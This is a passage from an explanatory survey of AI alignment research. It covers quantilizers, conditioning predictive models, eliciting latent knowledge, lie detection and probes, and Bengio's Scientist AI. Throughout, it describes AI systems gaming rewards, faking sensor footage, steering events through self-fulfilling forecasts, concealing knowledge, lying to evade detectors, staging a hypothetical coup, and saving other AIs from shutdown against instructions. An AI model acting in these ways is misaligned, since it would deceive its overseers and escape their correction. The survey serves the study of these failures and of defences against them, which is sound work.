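The quantilizer therefore never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for Hugh. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the measure of success overlooks, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability for a, then

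expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Hugh's expected harm.

For example, suppose that one in a million of the trades Hugh might make would crash a market and do $1 billion of damage, and that the rest are harmless. Suppose also that the most profitable trade is one that would cause a crash.

| Who picks the trade | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| a copy of Hugh | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
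| a quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |
| a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| a maximizer | certain | $1 billion |

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 always makes a trade that ranks in Hugh's best 1%, and its risk is at most a hundred times his. The programmer doesn't need to know which trades are dangerous, only that Hugh seldom makes them. Taylor shows that no strategy that keeps risk within this kind of limit does better.

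The guarantee weakens over many decisions. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of ten steps separately, it can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was for Hugh. Ranking whole plans instead of steps brings this limit back down to 10, but the program then selects only once for the entire plan.

The assumption that c(a) is never negative also matters. Suppose that 1% of Hugh's actions do $1 million of hidden harm and another 1% do $1 million of hidden good, so his average hidden cost is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might select only the harmful actions and lose $1 million every time, even though the bound, 1/q times Hugh's average cost, is zero. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

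Carey also tried quantilizers on three games in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In pinball, for example, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained to maximize the stated reward cheated in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them on the real aim. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation at making a simulated figure hop forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. A learned quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, and in these games the losses from approximation seem to have about cancelled the gains from selection.

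### What a predictor can't rule out

Even an excellent predictor of Hugh causes a problem, because the quantilizer's bound applies to the predicted Hugh, not the real one. Suppose the real Hugh would never email the company's passwords to a stranger, but the request is unfamiliar and the predictor gives sending that email a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that probability to 1 in 100.

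*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how serious this can become. It studies an agent that seeks reward but may depart from the predictor only by a limited amount, measured by KL divergence. To calculate this, take the ratio of the agent's probability for each action to the predictor's, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the agent's actions. Developers use a penalty of this kind when they train chatbots.

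The predictor in the proof considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. One hypothesis is that Hugh will go on behaving as he always has. Another is that he will do so until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records perfectly. If the second takes ten more bits to write down, it gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first, and no amount of data from before the event can change that ratio. An agent that waits for the event and then seeks reward by any means for the rest of its life uses only about ten bits of its budget in total.

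More data helps only because more of the simple novelties have already occurred in it, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The theorem is about an ideal predictor that nobody can build, but they also found evidence that the problem matters in practice when they trained a real language model for reward under such a penalty.

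Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already proved that if an event would be unlikely if the person acted throughout, its probability under such an imitator also has an upper bound. They also proved that the requests for help quickly become rarer. Consulting Hugh when the predictor is unsure protects against unfamiliar situations much better than consulting him at random. Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because the exact method needs too much computation to run.

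### Conditioning a predictor on better circumstances

A predictor that knows about the wider world can forecast what people would do in circumstances that have never arisen. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this could go. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever text its developers' data collection would pick up. The model takes a prompt as text that has been collected, infers what kind of world would contain it, and predicts what would come next. If the prompt shows a research team starting a project and then the heading of its final report a year later, the model has to work out what the team would have discovered.

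Small changes to the prompt can greatly change the output. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is what an article with that title would probably say. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model began to present a solution. We can't tell from the text whether that was its best attempt. The prompt can specify only what people would observe, such as a report and its endorsements, so it can't specify that the report is correct.

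The bound for quantilizers also applies to prompts. If the predictor assigns an observation probability q, conditioning on it can make any other event up to 1/q times as likely. A prompt that describes a one-in-a-million success can therefore produce outcomes to which the predictor had assigned extremely low probability.

Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned that the predictor will predict text written by another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two great human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a malign superintelligent AI already exists and would fake whatever the developers are looking for. If human researchers had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the requested report, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the predictor will forecast human work. If they had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance,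 the odds are about 100 to 1 that it will forecast the AI's work, which might be a report written to manipulate its readers. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, just as a human expert would be a bad adviser if they tried to give the advice a malign superintelligence would give.

Developers could describe a world with less AI, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories or where the researchers have survived a nuclear war. But these events are also improbable, and an AI that already existed could fake the evidence for them. Training only on older data would lower the predictor's estimate of the probability that such an AI exists, but it would also leave out everything recent. Developers could also ask for many short pieces of research instead of one long one. They could never feed one output into the next request, though, because a year's research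 that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI. That restriction rules out most schemes where answers build on other answers, as in HCH.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can cause the event it predicts, as in a bank run. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, those people may sell and cause the fall. A model that chose the forecast most likely to come true would push the market towards outcomes that are easy to predict. On a larger scale this would be alarming, because the model could favour forecasts that lead to people's deaths, which would make the future easier to predict.

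Readers can't always protect themselves by ignoring bad news, since someone who hears that the price of something they own will fall is still better off selling it. When ignoring bad news does protect them, the model has an incentive to look for predictable futures that only seem good to them.

Ordinary training does not show whether a model will behave like this. A language model learns from text that already exists, so its predictions during training never affect the right answer. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes a model for taking its own influence into account.

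One precaution, similar to Armstrong and O'Rorke's, is to have the model forecast a world in which a random draw has led people to ignore its output. But that world may contain other predictors that forecast this model's output and publish the result, so the model's forecast could still influence events. Specifying the draw's result might also raise the probability the model assigns to an AI having tampered with it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI, benign or malign, which is harder to arrange with a prompt.

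Hubinger and colleagues call another failure anthropic capture. A predictor might infer that its training data came from a simulation, and it would then have to forecast what the simulation's operators will do. A future AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor and changing them at a chosen moment, so that the predictor in the real world forecasts the change too. No prompt can exclude this, because whatever the prompt describes could also be simulated. A predictor that treated its data as coming from one particular physical process would be immune, but Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers would have to examine its internal workings to be confident that they had one.

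They recommend asking only for work that people could conceivably do, up to roughly what a highly capable group could achieve in five years under perfect conditions. The predictor can infer from a harder request that an AI must have done the work, so the method does not scale indefinitely. They hope the first models able to transform the world will stay below this limit and can help align later models.

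### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic about plain imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes the imitator to be indistinguishable from people, any argument that imitation would lead to extinction needs a careful defence at every step.

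Cohen and Hutter reply to six such arguments, three about goals that might arise inside the predictor and three about imitation itself. One argument is that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a person would", so an imitator might learn to pursue X by the best possible means, including a takeover. They answer that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people except in a few special contexts is a complicated explanation. The hypothesis that Hugh will abruptly start maximizing reward is too complicated in this way to dominate the forecast, so a program that just samples from the forecast will seldom act on it. But the hypothesis keeps some weight, which is enough for an agent that searches for reward to act on it.

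Another argument comes from a story by Gwern, in which an AI concludes that it is the superintelligence in a tale about a takeover and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out, so a faithful imitation of the author wouldn't know either. This reply works if people wrote all of the data, but not in Hubinger and colleagues' case, where the predictor believes that real AIs wrote some of the text and the prompt asks for something that only they could have written.

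Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument by Christiano that resembles anthropic capture. In it, intelligent beings in another universe broadcast data that match ours, hoping that a predictor will treat them as the source of its data and copy the "mistakes" they insert later. To match our data, the beings have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. But a predictor could leave out the beings and suppose that the data came from a random world worth influencing, which is a shorter explanation and fits equally well. This is a good reply to an argument from simplicity, but it is less clear that it answers Hubinger and colleagues, who worry about simulations that a future AI on Earth might actually run.

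The main argument depends on how people would behave with powers that nobody has had. No one has taken over the world, but everyone so far has lacked the means, and some people would surely have tried if they had them. Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction is stronger, since even most tyrants want subjects, but it doesn't rule out terrible outcomes short of extinction. An imitator no more capable than the people it copies would also lack the means to take over, so the limit on its capability makes it safer in that respect, though also less useful.

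Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators should restrict AI agents that plan over the long term but need not apply the same rules to imitation learners. Their argument does not cover the reward-based training that most chatbots receive after learning to imitate.

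## From a predictor to an honest question-answerer

Even an excellent predictor may not answer its owner's questions, because it forecasts data, such as the next frame of a video, and most questions are about the events behind the data. To forecast what a security camera will show, a system may have to infer that a burglar is about to tamper with the camera, but it outputs only the predicted image. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a system to report what it has inferred. A solution would reduce the problem of building an honest question-answerer to that of building a predictor. It would also provide the honesty that Christiano assumes when he builds an agent from a question-answerer.

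### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond with so many locks, sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate it. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People judge which forecasts look good, and a model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for the actions whose forecast looks best.

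Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The people judging the footage can't tell the difference, because it looks the same in both cases. More cameras would help for a while, but a good enough planner might fake the footage from all of them, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

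The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, because otherwise it couldn't have forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor knows about the theft in this sense. They have no formal definition of knowledge, so they consider only clear cases, where the question is unambiguous, one answer is definitely wrong, and the predictor's accuracy depends on getting the fact right.

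One remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in English. Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest when they can't be sure. But at least two different reporters would do well in this training.

The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's model that corresponds to the diamond and uses it to report where the diamond is. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

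| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | an empty stand | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | a diamond | no | yes |

People can label only cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters are always right. Labelling errors even favour the simulator. If people mislabel 1% of the cases, the simulator can copy their mistakes and score 100%, while the translator scores 99%. An owner who ends up with the simulator learns from it only what the footage already showed.

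### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a better method by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be possible, and the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong even though the predictor had the right one. Christiano and colleagues defend this harsh standard by arguing that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

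The builder might first try to improve the labels. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who watch the footage, and then labels the result truthfully. The camera's software might have a hundred flaws that a person could think of. If the operator exploits one that the observers don't check, a reporter that simulates the observers will get the case wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an ideally careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter passes every test, but it will still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human has discovered.

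AI assistants could teach people about transistors, perhaps with the help of amplification or debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. But a system that can explain its discoveries may need far more computation to train than one that only predicts well. The breaker wins again, because Christiano and colleagues want a competitive solution, which needs little more computation than the predictor already does.

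The builder can also try to favour the translator without new labels by penalizing some feature of the simulator, such as its complexity. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how people understand the world, whereas the translator only needs a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the model of people takes 10 million numbers to specify and the dictionary takes 1 million, a penalty on complexity selects the translator. But a larger predictor may need a larger dictionary, especially if it represents the world in terms of atoms or fields and the dictionary has to define "diamond" in those terms. If the dictionary grows to 100 million numbers while the model of people stays at 10 million, the same penalty selects the simulator.

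Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through the whole scene as a person would. As the predictor grows, it does more work for the translator to reuse, so the translator's advantage might last. The breaker replies that the training questions may not require much reasoning from the simulator. The simulator's computation time would then stay small and fixed, while the translator might have to look through trillions of variables. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this counterexample conclusive, because a clever choice of training questions might make the simulator slower than the translator.

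Another idea uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor presumably works out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so developers could penalize a reporter that waits for the predicted footage before answering. The breaker imagines a very competent thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are certain to think so.

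In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes for proposals that survived every counterexample published by then. ARC then presented new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One winning idea was that honest answers should change gradually when the world does. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on until the movement fits between two frames. The translator says "stolen" every time. The simulator says "stolen" until the movement becomes invisible, then abruptly switches to "safe", so developers could penalize abrupt changes in the answers. ARC objects that developers have to measure changes in the predictor's internal state, which need not match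 changes in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what it believes.

Other proposals would reward a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with some task, since the truth is more useful than a human's mistaken beliefs. But the reporter could pass on useful information in code. Where people are unsure of the answer, it could choose whichever plausible falsehood encodes that information.

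These counterexamples don't prove that ELK is impossible, or even that the simplest method would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because translating what the predictor already understands may be the most natural way to answer. But they have no argument that the training must do so. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works in every case.

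ARC is currently looking for explanations of how a neural network's calculations produce its behaviour. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that such an explanation could show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A solution could exist even if ARC doesn't achieve those goals in time.

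### What a solution would be worth

Christiano and colleagues think ELK may contain much of the difficulty of *outer alignment*, the problem of finding a reward we would be happy for an AI to maximize. In their example, developers train an AI to bake delicious cakes by rewarding it for high ratings. Once the AI is capable enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks forever.

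To avoid this, developers would search for the knowledge that makes the cakes so good, without training an AI that pursues ratings. People with AI assistants would then use that knowledge themselves. The knowledge might be an incomprehensible simulation of the world, in which case they would need a solution to ELK to identify what in the simulation corresponds to people being alive. People could then score possible futures, and developers could use the scores to train a new AI. So outer alignment would reduce to ELK, a good way of searching for knowledge, and good AI assistants. Neither the search method nor the assistants exist yet in the form the plan needs.

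The reporter would only have to answer ordinary questions, not whether the distant future is good. A person would ask what happens over the next day to various possible versions of themselves, such as whether they eat and whether anyone tampers with their brain. They would then pick the version they most trust to make the next choice. That version would pick another, and so on, until someone much wiser judged the AI's action. This process replaces the virtual environment in Christiano's earlier definition of reflection with something closer to ordinary life. The proposal assumes that an AI can keep people safe while it pursues complicated plans, and small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that anyone who makes choices that affect who they will become already runs this risk.

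*Inner alignment* would not reduce to ELK so directly. An AI trained with a perfect reward could still be pretending to be aligned, and seek power once deployed. But Christiano and colleagues expect the same techniques to help, since both problems require a way to favour an honest system over another that scores just as well in training. ELK also leaves aside what human values are, which decision theory an AI should follow, and what it means for an AI to be corrigible (willing to accept correction). Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that their Scientist AI needs less than a full solution to ELK.

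### Looking for the truth inside a network

Early experiments used probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe usually learns from labelled examples, which brings back the problem of who supplies the labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need any, called contrast-consistent search. It shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a probe to assign the two versions probabilities p(yes) and p(no) that make

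(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

as small as possible. The left-hand term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The right-hand term is small when the probe commits itself. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The hope was that little in a network apart from its knowledge would fit this pattern.

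*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, suppose the probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe has learned nothing about which answers are true.

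The proof only shows that such probes can exist, so the paper also tests which probes training finds. In one experiment, a language model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" every time. In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion, much as a human simulator would.

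Probes trained with labels did better. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model given Bob's name accepts any sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66. The researchers trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob.

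They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average on Bob's hard questions, and one that had learned the truth scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained on easy questions closed 75% of this gap, scoring about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search, trained without labels on all the questions, closed 15%.

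This is some evidence for the optimistic view of ELK. The training data fitted two descriptions, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model will give", and the probes mostly learned the first. But these models had learned both the truth and the mistakes from human labels, and hard sums involve the same concepts as easy ones.

### Getting models to reveal what they conceal

More recent experiments use models trained to withhold something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of these models. One gives hints about a word but never says it, one follows a coded instruction without revealing it, and one tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller model, the auditor, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it.

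The experimenters got the best results by writing the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. The auditor then identified the gender or the coded instruction more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. This method did much less well with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

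Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to detect. In an earlier version of the study, the training data were so narrow that they left traces of the secret throughout the model's activations, which made the tools for reading activations look much better than they were. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese language models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models with secrets planted for an experiment. These models often give false answers about the censored topics but sometimes give true ones, so they evidently have the information. The experimenters asked 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored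 model.

In ten ordinary attempts at each question, one model gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on honesty examples unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73%. The examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have had them already. When the experimenters showed a model from the same family its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's truthfulness nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

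These results are impressive, but they may reflect weak concealment more than honesty, since fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and filling the prompt with unrelated exchanges also brought out more of the truth. No method removed all the false answers. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, by Anthropic researchers, reports similar gains, with general honesty training raising honesty from 27% to 65% across five test settings. That is still far below what a construction that calls an honest question-answerer thousands of times would need.

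There is also little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separately measures whether a model's beliefs are correct and whether it states those beliefs when pressured to lie. It found that larger models are more accurate but not more honest.

Developers could try to train a model to be honest by penalizing answers that a lie detector flags, but the model might learn to evade the detector instead. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this training reduced deception only when the detector caught a large share of lies, the model learned from stored answers instead of producing new ones during training, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

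### Models that read other models

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something very close to ELK's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in English as input, and answers the question. In practice it is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. The oracles worked on kinds of input they were not trained on, and matched or beat earlier tools on tests of finding out what is wrong with a model.

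Activation oracles also have the reporter's problem. An oracle learns from questions whose answers its trainers know, so it might learn to reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. It may also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present and whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Some researchers ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree, a practice that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) examines. Like any vote among copies of one system, this can filter out random inventions but not the consistent mistakes of a human simulator.

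*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, where it can use the model's internal states directly. This persona, too, has to learn honesty from examples that someone can check.

### When the examiners don't know the answer

To call a false statement a lie, we need to know that the speaker believes otherwise. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may believe it, or may just produce the words automatically.

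So they trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning while the answer denied it. They then tested four lie detectors, measuring each by its average accuracy on lies and on truthful statements, so that guessing scores 0.5. On models that had only been prompted to lie, the typical scores of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning were between 0.81 and 0.85, and detection worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, those scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that reads the reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had selected these models for cases where their reasoning revealed the lie.

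Other detectors also do badly outside their training conditions. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that on unfamiliar kinds of lies, their trained detectors barely beat models that were simply prompted to look for lies. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, all five probes tested did significantly worse than chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

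Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all such tests. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can already detect in some way, which leaves out the best-hidden lies.

The experiments with planted secrets and censored models therefore support only the claim that simple methods will often bring out a fact that people would recognise as true and that training has only taught the model to withhold. Extending this claim to models that know more than their examiners is a much bigger step, because in these experiments somebody always had the right answers and could use them to find out which methods worked. The results also do not show whether the methods produce a direct translator or a simulator of a well-informed human, since both would say what happened in Tiananmen Square. Anthropic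 researchers accordingly class eliciting latent knowledge as hard to supervise, unlike deception, which has public benchmarks.

The more relevant tests withhold the answers from the examiner, as Mallen and colleagues did by training probes only on easy questions. Researchers could make the gap between easy and hard questions much wider than it was in 2023. But they can only mark the hard questions if they know the answers, so the tests can't include facts that no human could understand, which are the ones where the builder fails in ELK.

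Examiners could also check a reporter's answers against evidence that emerges later. If the reporter says that the diamond is gone while the footage still shows it, and the diamond turns up at a dealer's a year later, the reporter was not just simulating someone who watched the footage. But it might be predicting what people will eventually find out. A reporter that did this would also pass the test, but it would say that a stolen diamond was safe whenever nobody would ever discover the theft.

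## From an honest predictor to a guardrail and a safe agent

Christiano and colleagues try to add an honest reporter to an existing predictor. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes to build the predictor differently, so that its forecasts are themselves honest answers to questions in English. He calls the system Scientist AI and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

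This is the most developed of the current reductions. The plan is to train a predictor that has no goals, use it as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AIs, and then turn it into an agent. In a May 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described this as reducing safety to the problem of training an honest system. He and his colleagues have since published a formal argument about the predictor, but not about the agent.

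### Why leave out goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces unwanted goals to both main ways of training AI. People write to persuade, to please or to protect themselves, so a system that learns to continue their text may also learn to pursue those aims. Bengio thinks this is the most likely reason why some AIs have saved other AIs from being shut down, against their instructions, since doing so hardly helps them earn reward.

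Reward causes a different problem, as with the AI that stages a coup to get top marks for its cakes. An AI that understood its own training could work out that it would get the most reward by taking over the computer that records it.

*The Scientist AI* (2025) breaks agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It proposes an intelligent system with limited affordances and no goals. One component generates theories to explain data, and another uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it, so Bengio and his co-authors expect the system to become safer as it becomes more capable.

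The 2025 paper makes this case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) supplies the mathematics.

### Claims, facts and the Bayesian posterior

Ordinary language models learn from text as it stands. LawZero would first turn each piece of text into a true statement, a step it calls contextualization. If a web page reads "Compound C is harmless", the record becomes "The manufacturer's website stated in 2025 that compound C is harmless", which is true even if the compound is harmful. LawZero would record only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven results as plain facts. The two kinds of record look different, so a user can later ask whether the compound is harmless rather than what someone would write about it.

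The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior, which gives every possible account of the world a probability before any data come in and favours shorter accounts. The posterior is the set of probabilities that follows from combining the prior with the data. For a statement y and a dataset D,

P(y | D) = P(y and D) / P(D).

Suppose the prior probability that compound C is harmless is 50%. The manufacturer would call it harmless 95% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. After reading the website, the probability is

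0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 61%.

A thousand sites that copy the manufacturer's claim add no evidence beyond the claim itself. But if an independent laboratory test clears 90% of harmless compounds and only 10% of harmful ones, a clear result raises the probability that the compound is harmless to 93%.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this posterior as accurately as it can, without distorting it to please anyone or influence events. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are sparse or misleading.

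On most subjects, the dataset contains many claims and few plain facts. Training therefore forces the predictor to estimate the probability that a claim is true whenever it has to explain why somebody made the claim. It must also estimate the probability of other explanations, such as that the manufacturer wants to sell the compound. A component called the Explainer proposes the explanations, and the predictor assigns their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will usually receive higher probabilities, because a single fact about the compound can account for what many people say about it.

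A lot depends on this assumption. The plain facts come mainly from mathematics, programming and laboratories, while many of the questions people care about concern psychology and politics. Bengio expects the predictor to give probabilities far from 0 and 1 where it has learned too little. But it could instead learn to answer factual questions with whatever a well-informed person would conclude, like the human simulator in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It would then be confident and sometimes wrong. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious and describes ELK as only partly mitigated, since the network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words. It also sets out what contextualization has to achieve but gives no procedure for it.

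### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor can still steer events, like the oracle that causes a bank run because the outcome is then easier to predict. To prevent this, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes consequence invariance, which means that developers may train the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Nothing in training may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its answers lead to. This also applies when developers choose between saved versions of the model, so a company could not keep whichever version its customers liked best. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers. Developers can add a record of what an answer caused to the data for a future training run, as one more observation.

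Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if, for any swap of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves their prior probabilities, it treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Such training can't favor a predictor for bringing about one of the swapped futures rather than the other.

In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 on a line and takes one step left or right at a time, and the announced forecast influences which way it goes. Left and right are equally likely beforehand. A predictor with the required symmetry that pushes the marker to the right at −3 must push it equally hard to the left at +3. It can't steer the marker to +5, because that would mean pushing right at both places. It could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

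The formal property thus protects only against steering towards outcomes that have an equally likely counterpart. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many real outcomes have one. A world without people, for instance, has no obvious counterpart. For such outcomes, the protection comes from the informal rule that training must never reward consequences.

### The safety bound

A network with random settings has no coherent goals, and neither does the exact posterior. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the difficulty is preventing training from producing such goals on the way from one to the other. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces them.

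The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and a limit on acceptable risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its guardrail-checked answers raises the probability of that event by more than the limit, compared with releasing nothing. This definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior because nobody knows the true ones.

Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

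P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R at the start of training, and during training it is at most C times its starting value. Averaging over the bands proves the bound. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a billion. But if C is a trillion, the bound is 1, which doesn't limit the risk, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small.

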